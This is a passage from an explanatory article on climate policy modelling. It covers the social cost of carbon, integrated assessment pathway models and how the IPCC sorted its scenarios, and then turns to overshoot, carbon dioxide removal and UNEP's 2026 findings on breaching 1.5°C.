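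The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using such estimates after a federal court ruling on fuel efficiency in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Obama administration set up an interagency working group, which in 2010 published a common set of values that included damage anywhere in the world. The group later asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for advice, and in 2017 the academies recommended a new modelling framework and a better approach to discounting.

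President Trump disbanded the group that year. The EPA produced new estimates that counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. For a 2019 rule on power plants, the estimates ranged from $1 to $8 a tonne. At 7%, $1 trillion of damage 100 years from now is worth only about $1.2 billion today, so damage that far off has little effect on the estimate. The domestic figure also leaves out most of the damage from a tonne emitted in Texas, because it happens abroad. One argument for counting that damage is that American rules might persuade other countries to cut emissions that harm Americans, but supporters of the domestic figure doubt that they would.

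The Biden administration restored the group and its earlier values, adjusted for inflation, with $51 as the central figure for a tonne emitted in 2020. The EPA then followed the academies' advice and rebuilt the estimate. Its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which accompanied a rule on pollution from oil and gas production, raised the central figure for 2020 emissions to $190, more than three times the old one (EPA 2024).

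The agency's central discount rate was 2%, and E&E News' *4 things to know about EPA's new climate damage metric* reports that the working group's was 3%. The lower rate accounts for most of the increase. When both estimates use 2.5%, the figure for emissions in 2030 rises from $89 to $140, or by 57%, and part of that rise comes from letting the new rate decline over time. The rest reflects newer research on damage, population and the climate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, an independent 2022 paper in *Nature*, supported a figure of this size. It estimated $185 with the same 2% discount rate, and a 5% to 95% range of $44 to $413.

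On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew all its estimates. His order, *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), published in the Federal Register, says the social cost of carbon suffers from "logical deficiencies" and has a poor basis in science. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies how to carry out the order. His *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) states that the government no longer maintains a common estimate. It directs agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and not to convert emissions into dollars even where courts make them count the tonnes.

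Clark's reason is that the uncertainties are too great. The memo lists eight, including the discount rate, future economic growth and the link between warming and damage. Pindyck had made similar complaints, and the objections on these points have some merit. The list also includes whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, a question the IPCC regards as settled.

Uncertainty about a cost is a poor reason to leave it out of a calculation. In the example above, leaving it out would cut the rule's climate benefit from $1.9 billion to nothing, as though a tonne were known to do no damage. The range in the *Nature* paper is very wide, but even its lower end is $44. Pindyck himself concluded that governments still need a way to design climate policy, but a simpler and more transparent one.

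The memo still appears on the White House list of guidance to agencies, but the EPA has begun repealing the rules themselves. In February 2026 it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA (2026) put the savings at more than $1.3 trillion. E&E News reported in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that the agency's own analysis found the costs of the repeal would exceed those savings. In September the agency repealed most of the greenhouse gas requirements for power plants and proposed repealing the rest, and EPA (2026) advertised savings of more than $300 billion. In *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental campaign group, Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) argue that the change will raise people's power bills.

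## Pathway models: the cheapest route to a fixed limit

Pathway models take a temperature limit or a carbon budget as given and compute a way to stay within it, usually the cheapest. Most of them leave out the damage from warming, so their results can't show whether 1.5°C is a better goal than 2°C. They contain far more detail than cost-benefit models such as DICE. They cover power stations, vehicles, steelworks and farmland in every part of the world, and produce a timetable for changing them.

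Governments rely on these timetables. In *Improving accuracy, complexity and policy relevance*, Gong, Minooei Fard and Tahri (2025) credit the models with shaping the European Union's emissions target for 2040 and China's goal of net zero by 2060. The Network for Greening the Financial System, which built the retracted damage estimates into its scenarios, also uses pathway models.

### From energy demand to a carbon price

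Four of the best-known models are REMIND, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research; MESSAGE, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna; IMAGE, from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency; and GCAM, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. REMIND and MESSAGE divide the world into about a dozen regions, IMAGE into 26 and GCAM into 32.

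The modellers supply projections of population and income for each region. These determine the demand for things that require energy, such as warm rooms, steel and travel. The model meets that demand through a chain of conversions. In the version Gong and colleagues describe, a mine produces coal, a power station turns it into electricity, the grid delivers the electricity and a heater warms the room. Several technologies compete at each link, each with its own cost, efficiency and emissions.

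Suppose a house needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year. A gas boiler that is 90% efficient burns about 13,300 kilowatt-hours of gas and emits 2.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours, and causes almost no emissions if the electricity comes from wind. Without a carbon price, the boiler may be cheaper. A carbon price of $220 a tonne adds almost $600 a year to the cost of the boiler, so the heat pump is cheaper unless it otherwise costs at least that much more to own and run. The largest models make such comparisons among hundreds or thousands of technologies.

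Most pathway models also include land use, because land used for energy crops can't also grow food or forest. Land-use change causes more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Annex III*, the methods appendix to the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions.

In outline, a computer solves this problem:

minimise the sum over all years of: cost of energy and land use ÷ (1 + r)^(years from now)

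so that: supply meets demand in every region and period

and: total carbon dioxide emissions ≤ carbon budget

Here r is the discount rate. Some models maximise welfare instead, which gives the same answer under certain assumptions. In practice, modellers often guess a carbon price for each year, run the model and add up the emissions. If the total exceeds the budget, they raise the price and rerun the model until the total fits. The final price is the cost of avoiding the last tonne. Unlike the social cost of carbon, it doesn't measure damage, and a stricter budget would raise it even if warming were harmless.

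The discount rate, over which Stern and Nordhaus disagreed, also affects when the cheapest plan cuts emissions. Under a fixed budget, a tonne avoided in 2070 counts as much as a tonne avoided in 2030. At a discount rate of 5%, spending $300 in 2070 is equivalent to spending $43 in 2030, so the cheapest plan would choose a $300 cut in 2070 over a $50 cut in 2030. At 1%, the same $300 is equivalent to $201 in 2030, and many more of the cuts come early. The carbon price in the cheapest plan therefore rises at roughly the discount rate.

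The published prices fit this pattern. The middle estimate for 1.5°C is $220 a tonne in 2030 and $630 in 2050, a rise of 5.4% a year. Most pathway models use discount rates of 3% to 5%, and the IPCC concedes that other values have been tested too little.

### The whole century or one step at a time

REMIND and MESSAGE solve for every period up to 2100 at once. Modellers call this perfect foresight because investments in 2030 already allow for fuel prices, demand and the carbon price in 2080. IMAGE and GCAM solve one period at a time, starting from the power stations and prices left by the previous period and without accounting for later ones.

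A gas-fired power station built in 2030 might last 40 years. A model with perfect foresight includes the 2050 carbon price in the plant's cost, so its solution probably leaves the plant out. In a step-by-step model, the same plant may look cheap in 2030 and then have to close early when the carbon price rises. Foresight also affects new technologies. If solar panels become 20% cheaper with every doubling of production, five doublings cut the price by two thirds. A model that solves for the whole century at once can include expensive panels early because they make later ones cheaper, but a step-by-step model has no such reason.

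Perfect foresight gives the best plan that the model's assumptions allow. The step-by-step method is closer to how companies and governments behave, although real investors look ahead somewhat. The plan it produces will almost certainly have a higher total cost over the century.

### Five storylines about the future

Assumptions about population and income mostly come from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines that researchers developed so that different models could use the same futures. The storylines differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to warming.

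| Storyline | Cutting emissions | Adapting | Routes to 1.5°C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSP1: sustainability | easier | easier | every model found one |
| SSP2: middle of the road | medium | medium | some models found one |
| SSP3: regional rivalry | hard | hard | none |
| SSP4: inequality | easier | hard | models struggled |
| SSP5: fossil-fuelled development | hard | easier | models struggled |

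*Chapter 3* of the IPCC's 2022 report, by Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues, puts world population in 2050 at 8.5 to 9.7 billion and economic growth until then at 2.7% to 4.1% a year. At those rates the world economy in 2050 would be 2.5 to 4 times as large as in 2015. The storylines contain no climate policy, which modellers add afterwards.

A model finds no route, as under SSP3, when its equations and the modellers' restrictions can't all hold at once. A route may still exist in the real world, and one that a model does find may be politically hopeless. The five storylines don't cover every future worth considering. Even the sustainability storyline assumes strong growth, and the IPCC notes that modellers could equally explore sustainable worlds with little or no growth. Most of the scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 report use SSP2.

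### One scenario from start to finish

The IPCC chose five illustrative pathways to show different strategies. Gunnar Luderer and colleagues used REMIND and its partner land model, MAgPIE, to produce the one that relies on renewable energy. The pathway's label in the IPCC's database, "DeepElec_SSP2_HighRE_Budg900", lists most of its inputs.

The population and income figures come from SSP2. "HighRE" means heavy use of renewable energy, and "DeepElec" means switching transport, heating and industry to electricity wherever possible. "Budg900" is a carbon budget of 900 billion tonnes. The count presumably starts well before 2020, because emissions between 2020 and net zero typically total only about 510 billion tonnes in the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios, and scenarios with a total of 890 billion end up close to 2°C.

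REMIND then applies a rising carbon price until emissions fit the budget. Coal and oil become expensive, so investment moves to wind and solar power, which become cheaper as production grows. The output lists each region's capacity, fuel use and emissions up to 2100. In the study's 1.5°C scenario, electricity supplies about two thirds of the energy consumers use by mid-century, roughly three times its present share. A simple climate model converts the emissions into temperatures, and the scenario falls in the IPCC's strictest category.

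The modellers built part of this result into the scenario by requiring a world that runs on renewable electricity, so the scenario can't be evidence that such a world is the only way to reach 1.5°C. It does show that one set of investments could meet the projected demand and stay within the budget, at costs the modellers thought reasonable.

### How the IPCC sorted 1,202 scenarios

For its 2022 report, the IPCC invited modelling teams to submit scenarios and received 2,266 global ones. It first compared the scenarios' early years with real data. Energy and industrial emissions in 2019, for example, had to be within 20% of the recorded 37.6 billion tonnes, and electricity from solar and wind in 2020 within 50% of the actual amount. These checks ruled out 580 scenarios. The solar and wind check ruled out 377, more than any other, although differences in accounting may explain some of those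 failures. Another 484 scenarios stopped before 2100 or lacked data on important gases, which left 1,202.

This vetting tested whether a scenario's starting point roughly matched the real world, not whether its future was plausible. The IPCC flagged some odd values for 2030 and 2040, such as an improbable expansion of nuclear power, but didn't exclude any scenarios because of them.

It then adjusted all the scenarios to the same historical emissions, filled in missing gases and ran each one through a simple climate model, MAGICC, at least several hundred times with different settings. This gave a range of temperatures for each scenario, which the IPCC used to sort the scenarios.

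| Warming | Scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5°C, with no or limited overshoot | 97 |
| 1.5°C in 2100, after a high overshoot | 133 |
| Below 2°C, with more than a 67% chance | 311 |
| Below 2°C, with more than a 50% chance | 159 |
| 2°C to 2.5°C | 212 |
| 2.5°C to 3°C | 97 |
| 3°C to 4°C | 164 |
| Above 4°C | 29 |

A scenario in the top category needs a better than even chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100, but only a 33% chance of never exceeding that limit before then.

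The IPCC's most quoted figure, a 43% cut in greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2030, is the median of these 97 scenarios. Riahi and colleagues give a range of 34% to 60%. World output in 2050 is 2.6% to 4.2% lower than it would be without the policies, not counting the benefits of less warming. That is a lot of money, equal to about a year of growth.

### From "most pathways" to "the limit requires"

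At the Dubai climate conference in 2023, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C "requires" cutting emissions by 43% by 2030. That figure is the median of a set of modelled pathways. Half of them cut emissions by less, so a 43% cut is not strictly required.

The scenarios are not a fair sample of the possible routes, as the IPCC acknowledges, so their median may be a poor guide. ENGAGE, a single project that compared several models, supplied 591 of the 1,202 scenarios, or 49%. Versions of REMIND and MESSAGE produced 61 of the 97 scenarios behind the 43% figure. Suppose one team submits ten variants with a 40% cut and five other teams submit one scenario each with a 55% cut. The median scenario cuts emissions by 40%, although five of the six teams found 55%. The IPCC recognised this kind of bias in places but did not use formal methods to correct it.

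Models in which emission cuts are expensive also often fail to produce any scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C, so the top category includes none of their results. The average cost of the scenarios in that category is therefore likely to be too low, and the IPCC warns that only "optimistic" models reach the lowest targets.

The 43% also depends on when cuts are assumed to start. These pathways normally begin worldwide cuts in the first period after 2020, while the scenarios in the IPCC's previous assessment began them between 2010 and 2015. The 43% therefore describes the cheapest course if the world had acted immediately, which it did not.

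Some findings are much more robust than others. If people can emit about 510 billion tonnes from 2020 onward, and emissions start at roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, a straight-line decline reaches zero in about 25 years. Net zero around the middle of the century therefore follows almost directly from the carbon budget, whatever solar panels or nuclear reactors cost. In nearly all the pathways, people also stop burning coal without capturing its emissions, and in all of them electricity generation increases.

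By contrast, the amount of land for energy crops in 2050 varies widely across the 1.5°C scenarios, from 56 million hectares (about the area of France) to 482 million (about one and a half times the area of India). The middle value is 199 million, but saying that 1.5°C "requires" that much would be nearly useless.

### How wrong the cost of solar power was

Agreement between models also means less when they share a mistake. Ten route planners might all recommend driving from Paris to Rome, but if they all use train fares that are four times too high, their agreement is weak evidence against taking the train.

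Something similar happened with solar power. A 2015 study from one of the large model comparisons listed an example cost of $3,500 per kilowatt for large solar plants in 2020, but by 2019 the typical cost was already closer to $1,000. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that the study's figures came from a 2008 analysis.

Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected almost 3,000 projections from pathway models of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. After ten years, solar power would cost 77% of its original price at the average projected rate and 20% at the actual rate, so the average projection implied a final cost almost four times the real one.

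If a model makes solar too expensive or limits how fast it can grow, something else has to supply the energy, perhaps nuclear power or crops. The models also overstated the efficiency of one alternative. Chatham House reports that four of them assumed 26% to 36% for power stations that burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide, whereas trials suggest 20% to 25%.

Modellers have since updated their solar costs, and the renewable scenario from Luderer's group shows how much that can change the cheapest route. But nobody knows which new technologies will become cheap as solar panels did. Gong and colleagues point out that the main scenarios often leave out technologies that are not yet fully commercial, such as sodium batteries and advanced geothermal energy, but increasingly include new methods of carbon dioxide removal. The high solar prices assumed in earlier models probably made cutting emissions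 look harder than it was. That is a reason to distrust the models' energy mixes and total costs, but not the carbon budget that constrains them.

### Rich and poor regions in the scenarios

A cost-minimising model places emissions cuts wherever they are cheapest. If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $30 in India and $150 in Germany, the model starts with the cuts in India. This keeps the total global cost down but doesn't determine who should pay.

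Most scenarios use the same carbon price everywhere, which takes a much larger share of income from poor people. Suppose the average person in one country earns $2,500 a year and emits 2 tonnes, and the average person in another earns $80,000 and emits 14 tonnes. At $220 a tonne, the first person's emissions would cost $440, or 18% of income, and the second person's would cost $3,080, or 4%. Governments could return the money to their citizens, but the first country would still face the bigger disruption. Riahi and colleagues confirm that economic costs under a uniform price are higher in poorer regions.

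Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman, researchers in India, examined 556 of the IPCC's scenarios and found that in 2050, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of developing Asia would still be below the world average. About 60% of the world's people live in these regions. They also found that large gaps between regions would remain in energy use, including fossil fuel use.

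Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, accept much of this criticism, although many of them build or use the models. They note that the modelling groups are still mainly in Europe, North America and Japan. But they find that income inequality falls about twice as fast in SSP2, the usual storyline, as in recent trends. Even at that rate, the income gap could still be very wide in 2050.

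Once governments use the scenarios to set targets, the regional results start to look like a division of the remaining carbon budget, in which a region gets a small share because it stays poor in the storyline. A modeller could reply that projecting inequality is not the same as approving of it, which would be a good answer if the scenarios were used only as projections.

Rich countries could compensate poorer ones for making the cheap cuts. Pachauri and colleagues cite estimates of the necessary transfers that range from a few hundred billion dollars to trillions, and it would be very hard to reach political agreement on them. They also describe a more modest approach, in which the European Union's scientific advisers compared scenarios for 2040 and recommended cutting emissions by 90% to 95% from 1990 levels. The advisers deliberately recommended a larger cut than in the median scenario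 because of Europe's large past emissions.

### Explorations, not forecasts

Modellers' general answer to many of these complaints is that their results are neither forecasts nor policy prescriptions. Chatham House reports that they often stress this, and also that nobody should treat the scenarios as a representative sample. The IPCC likewise warns readers not to interpret its ranges as likelihoods. On this view, a scenario explores what would follow from certain assumptions, and governments that write "requires" into a decision have misread it.

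This defence is fair for individual scenarios but less convincing for the collection as a whole, because somebody has to decide which futures to explore, and policymakers tend to consider those that have been modelled. Chatham House gives an example from 2007, when researchers were choosing a few standard pathways for the IPCC's next assessment. Only one modelling group had produced the lowest candidate, which relied heavily on energy crops and burying emissions. An EU-funded project then invited the two main European teams to produce similar pathways, and the low candidate displaced a slightly higher one. The IPCC also publishes medians, so it should expect people to quote them.

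### Discard, repair or supplement

Some critics would do without the models. Richard Rosen and Edeltraud Guenther argued that nobody can know what technologies will cost decades from now, so the calculated cost of cutting emissions is meaningless. In Rosen's view, governments should cut emissions as fast as they can. The solar error supports the claim that future costs can't be known. But a government cutting as fast as it can would still need to know whether there is enough land for its energy crops, or enough electricity for its cars and steelworks at the same time. Gong and colleagues argue that any replacement for the models would also have to balance these demands under an emissions limit, and would run into many of the same problems.

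Modellers are already improving these models. Most global models assume that electricity can flow anywhere in a region without cables, and their time steps are too long to capture calm nights, when wind and solar power produce little. Modellers are therefore linking global models to detailed electricity models. They are also adding subsidies, bans and efficiency standards, because few governments rely on a carbon price alone. Pachauri and colleagues want modellers to build fair shares and decent living standards into scenarios from the start, instead of mostly checking for fairness afterwards as they do now. More detailed models need more computing power and data, but many poorer countries lack good historical records of energy use.

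The third option is to keep the models and combine them with other evidence. The British government's climate advisers have used global pathways to estimate how much world emissions must fall, a national model to plan Britain's share, and a detailed electricity model to check that the plan would work. Other methods can cover what a cost-minimising model leaves out, such as companies' efforts to protect their profits.

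Researchers debated these options at a Tyndall Centre conference at the University of East Anglia on 8 September 2025. *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* (Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) summarises the session. Gaurav Gharde of the University of Manchester criticised the models' economic assumptions and said their reliance on carbon dioxide removal reinforces inequality and conflicts over land. Rachel Warren of the Tyndall Centre defended the models as essential when modellers use them openly. Clair Gough, also from Manchester, cited the 1990s acid rain negotiations, in which a model helped turn emissions into national targets, and argued that a model can inform such bargaining but not replace it. Most participants agreed that the models are "indispensable but incomplete".

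In an example from the session, planners in Vienna had used model pathways to decide how to replace fossil heating in homes. Surveys then found that residents opposed the plans, and the planners revised them. The model could compare the costs of different heating systems, but it had no information about what people would accept in their homes.

Chapman and colleagues also recommend publishing several families of scenarios side by side, some that minimise cost and others that put ecosystems, resilience or fairness first. Readers could then see what each priority costs and who would pay, which they can't see from a single median. Modelling teams would need money and staff to produce these scenarios. For the IPCC's next assessment, the IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* again invites teams to submit their work, so the new collection will also contain only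 scenarios that have been funded.

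## Overshoot: what happened when the limit came within reach

Overshoot, which means exceeding a temperature limit for a time and later returning below it, is common in the results of pathway models. More than half of the IPCC's 2022 scenarios that end the century at about 1.5°C first exceed that limit by a wide margin. Net zero only stops the warming. Lowering the temperature again requires net-negative emissions, meaning that people take more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in. Nobody has yet removed carbon dioxide on the scale this requires.

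### How removal entered the scenarios

In 2001 the researchers Kenneth Möllersten and Michael Obersteiner proposed generating energy with negative emissions by burning plants in power stations and burying the carbon dioxide. Plants take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow, so this process leaves less of it in the air than before. Oil and gas companies were already experimenting with capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but that at best brings emissions close to zero. Bloomberg's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it* (2025) describes the 2001 proposal as a back-up plan in case renewable energy and other measures grew too slowly.

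IPCC scientists took up the idea at a meeting in 2007 and included it in their scenarios. Bednar (2025), in *The Carbon Removal Obligation*, traces the lowest warming that scenarios could reach by 2100. It was about 3°C in the IPCC's 2001 report and 2°C to 2.4°C in 2007, with the first scenarios that used bioenergy and carbon capture. By the 2013 assessment it was 1.5°C to 1.7°C. The technology had by then become standard even in less ambitious scenarios because it was cheap in the models. The 2018 special report assessed scenarios that ended the century below 1.5°C.

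Global emissions grew throughout this period, which should have made low limits harder to reach, yet each report found them more attainable. Bednar attributes this largely to carbon removal, and argues that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals depend on it. When governments adopted "well below" 2°C in 2015, recent reports had shown them that 2°C was feasible, but that finding relied on a carbon removal industry that hardly existed.

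### Why the cheapest plan waits

Suppose a government can avoid a tonne of emissions today for $100, or let the tonne into the air and remove it in 2080 for $300. At a discount rate of 5%, the removal costs

$300 ÷ 1.05^54 = $300 ÷ 13.9 = about $21.50

in today's money. A model that minimises total cost chooses the removal, although it is three times as expensive when the bill arrives. The two options cost the same at a discount rate of about 2%, and below that the model makes the cut now.

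Late emission cuts benefit from the same arithmetic, but removal, unlike cuts, can bring a country's emissions below zero. This lets a model exceed the carbon budget and remove the excess later. With a budget of 500 billion tonnes, the world could emit 700 billion by 2060 and remove 200 billion by 2100. The net total is 500 billion, so the scenario meets its limit at the end of the century. In between, the planet is up to 0.09°C warmer than if the world had stayed within the budget. Most pathway models leave out climate damage, so the extra warming doesn't add to the costs they calculate.

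Overshoot would harm people, and part of the damage would outlast it. A reef that dies at 1.8°C doesn't reappear when the temperature returns to 1.5°C, and neither does an extinct species. Ice sheets respond so slowly that sea level would keep rising for centuries. Bednar expects that limiting such delayed effects could require net-negative emissions long after 2100.

The sum also assumes that somebody will pay the $300. Today a government that taxes carbon earns money from every tonne emitted. Once removals exceed emissions, the tax brings in less than the removals cost, and the government has to raise the difference every year from voters who may feel no responsibility for their grandparents' emissions. Investing $21.50 now at 5% would produce the $300 by 2080, but nobody has set up that fund, or the one that Nordhaus's argument about compensating future generations would need. Bednar proposes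 making emitters legally liable for removing what they emit, and charging them for as long as the carbon stays in the air. The cost of delay would then appear in today's accounts, but the scheme would require companies, or at least their debts, to survive for half a century.

### Did modelled removal excuse delay?

In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters argued that relying on future carbon removal was a high-stakes gamble, not insurance. A government that emits more now because it expects to remove the carbon later gets no compensation if the technology fails, and is left with the extra warming. Anderson and Peters wanted governments to plan their emission cuts assuming that removal would not work at scale.

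A model comparison published in 2019 found that including direct air capture, in which machines extract carbon dioxide from the air, could lower the carbon price needed in 2030 by up to half. If the world followed that plan and the technology then expanded more slowly than projected, warming could exceed the limit by as much as 0.8°C in 2100. *From Zero to Hero* (Fuhrman, McJeon and colleagues, 2019) cites the result in its review of how models handle carbon removal.

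The IPCC says it maps the options for governments without recommending any. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the relationship between science and politics, replied that the map changes what people consider possible. Once bioenergy with carbon capture appeared in most routes to 2°C, it looked like an established option, although hardly anyone outside the modelling community had discussed whether they wanted it. Workman, Dooley and colleagues similarly complained that carbon removal was being "baked into" international targets without public debate. Some of the scenarios they examined involved removing up to 15 billion tonnes a year, which would require an industry as large as oil and gas.

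Laurie Laybourn, who runs a think tank on climate risk, told Bloomberg that people used the results without knowing the assumptions, and that this gave them "political cover" to call 2°C and 1.5°C possible.

In *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (2019), Joeri Rogelj and others accepted that aiming only for a temperature in 2100 could encourage delaying emissions cuts and removing carbon dioxide later. They proposed that modellers first choose a peak temperature, then decide separately whether temperatures should stay there or fall. The ENGAGE project, which supplied about half of the IPCC's 2022 scenarios, compared the two approaches. It found that avoiding a large overshoot requires more investment in the next few decades but leaves the economy better off later in the century, which weakens the economic case for late removal.

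The amount of removal also depends on the constraints modellers set. Most of the scenarios that Fuhrman and colleagues reviewed minimised the cost of meeting a limit in 2100, without realistic restrictions on how quickly removal could grow. Scenarios with such restrictions, or with goals for food and land, generally used much less removal and cut emissions sooner. They also required large changes in how people live.

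Another reply is that net zero requires removal in any case, to offset emissions that are very hard to eliminate, such as those from aviation and fertiliser. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) finds that in cost-effective scenarios compatible with the Paris Agreement, emission cuts make up at least 80% of the effort to reach net zero, and removal makes up the rest. The need for offsets is a good answer to those who would leave removal out of the models altogether, but it doesn't address the objection to using removal in place of cuts that countries could make now.

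Möllersten and Obersteiner raised that objection themselves in November 2025, just before the climate conference in Belém, Brazil. They told Bloomberg that they had meant removal to clean up past emissions, and Obersteiner said they had warned from the start that it should "never be used as an excuse to delay emission reductions". Most countries with net zero goals now rely on removal. About 60 countries had updated their climate plans in the previous two years, and none of those plans included a target for producing less oil or gas.

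The critics are right that a least-cost model with a 5% discount rate and a target only for 2100 will favour delay, whatever its builders intended. It is harder to show that governments delayed because of the models. Emissions were rising quickly before 2007, when few politicians had heard of negative emissions, and governments have always had simpler reasons for postponing cuts, such as fuel prices and elections. The scenarios probably had more influence on what governments promised. In 2015, models without carbon removal would have produced no routes to 1.5°C, or only extremely disruptive ones, and governments might have left the figure out of the Paris Agreement or been more candid about what it involved.

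### Removal in the models and in the world

| | Billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year |
| --- | --- |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture by mid-century, average of 1.5°C scenarios from 2018 | about 12 |
| All removal in 2050, newest 1.5°C scenarios | 8.75 |
| All removal in 2050, countries' pledges | 3.6 |
| New forests, average for 2014–2023 | 2.2 |
| All newer methods, 2025 | 0.002 |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture, 2025 | 0.0005 |

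The first figure comes from Fuhrman and colleagues, the next two from Edwards and colleagues, and the rest from *Current levels of CDR* (carbon dioxide removal) by Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026).

Bioenergy with carbon capture would have to grow more than 20,000-fold to reach the level in the 2018 scenarios. It shrank from 0.61 million tonnes in 2023 to 0.51 million in 2025. Only three plants were operating in 2025, all in the United States. The largest, in Illinois, stopped injecting carbon dioxide underground for almost a year after its operators detected fluid moving in the storage reservoir.

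Forests currently do nearly all carbon dioxide removal. They are cheap and familiar, but they compete with farms for land, and a fire can release in a week the carbon that trees took decades to absorb. Smith and colleagues warn that their figure for forests is probably too high because the models ignore disturbances such as fire.

The newer methods include direct air capture and biochar, a charcoal that farmers mix into soil. They grew by 36% a year between 2020 and 2025. If that continued for another 25 years, they would remove more than 4 billion tonnes in 2050, exceeding the 3.5 billion that the newest scenarios require. But the scenarios also require 70 million tonnes by 2030, so these methods would have to double every year until then. Projects already operating or under construction would bring capacity to only 8.4 million tonnes, and in recent years companies have built about a fifth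 of what they planned.

Paying for removal is also a problem. Estimates of its cost range from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne, and it has no natural market, because a buyer gets only cleaner air that everyone else shares. According to Edwards and colleagues, Microsoft made 82% of purchases from the newer methods, and it has recently adjusted the pace of its buying. In June 2026, Massimo Tavoni, a climate economist in Milan, told the news agency AFP that interest in removal was much lower than two or three years earlier (Terra Daily, *Carbon dioxide removal slow to take off, alarming scientists*).

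The newest scenarios use less removal than those of 2018, which suggests that the criticism had some effect. But delaying emissions cuts increases the amount of removal needed. Carbon Brief's *The current state of ‘carbon dioxide removal’ around the world* (2026) compares a scenario with the fastest plausible cuts to one that follows current targets until 2035 and then switches to equally ambitious action. Removal in 2100 is 15.3 billion tonnes a year in the first and 23.6 billion in the second, which is more than half of current annual emissions. A ten-year delay adds at least 150 billion tonnes to the total removal needed over the century.

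### The breach becomes unavoidable

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C per decade, according to Forster and colleagues. At that rate it will reach 1.5°C in about five years. The rate is high because greenhouse gas emissions are at a record level and because air pollution, which hides some of the warming, is falling. The year 2024 was already more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average, but scientists judge the limit by averages over decades because a single year also reflects natural variation.

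The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a report on the consequences, *Limiting Overshoot*, on 2 September 2026. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, said 1.5°C was still the goal but the world would now have to approach it from above. In PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says in report*, the climate scientist Andrew Weaver, who did not work on the report, says the limit is not "some magical climate cliff" and every tenth of a degree still matters. But crossing it brings some real thresholds closer.

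UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report, published on 21 October as "The point of return", calls the breach "imminent and unavoidable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. The executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), says that overshoot can no longer be kept below 0.1°C. In the best scenario still available, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

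If every government did what the scenario requires, there would be a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, but only about a 50% chance of getting back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. The scenario also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly eight years of current emissions. At $200 a tonne, that would cost $64 trillion, about half of what the world economy produces in a year.

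The required cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are far larger than the pledged ones.

| Cut from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest-overshoot scenario | 18% | 45% |
| Full implementation of current pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

UNEP measures the gap between the pledges and the 1.5°C scenario in tonnes. For 2035 the gap is now 16 billion tonnes, but against last year's scenario it would have been 25 billion. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, explains that the gap shrank because the benchmark got worse. In the old scenario, cuts started in 2020 and warming peaked at about 1.6°C, whereas in the new one cuts start in 2025 and warming peaks higher, so the same pledges look better against it. A minister who followed only the size of the gap might mistake the change for considerable progress, in a year when fossil emissions rose.

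The modellers have also become stricter about what counts as possible. The new scenario includes "guardrails" that tie the near-term growth of wind, solar, nuclear power and carbon storage to current trends and planned projects, and restrict bioenergy to protect food supplies and wildlife. Earlier models could nearly always meet the limit by including more carbon removal later. With these restrictions and the emissions of the past few years, a substantial overshoot is now unavoidable in the models.

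The world is heading for more warming than in the best scenario. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, projects 2.7°C of warming in 2100 under current policies. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, and 1.9°C if they also keep every net zero promise. UNEP projects 2.8°C under current policies. None of these projections is an overshoot in the strict sense, because the temperature does not return to 1.5°C this century in any of them.

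Climate Action Tracker also wants governments to aim for 1.2°C to 1.3°C by 2100, lower than in UNEP's scenario, because 1.5°C is already dangerous for reefs and perhaps for the Amazon. Climate Analytics, one of the organisations behind the tracker, objected in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that UNEP's September report contained little about phasing out fossil fuels. A report about coming back from 1.8°C could easily make 1.8°C seem acceptable, much as the earlier scenarios made removal seem acceptable.

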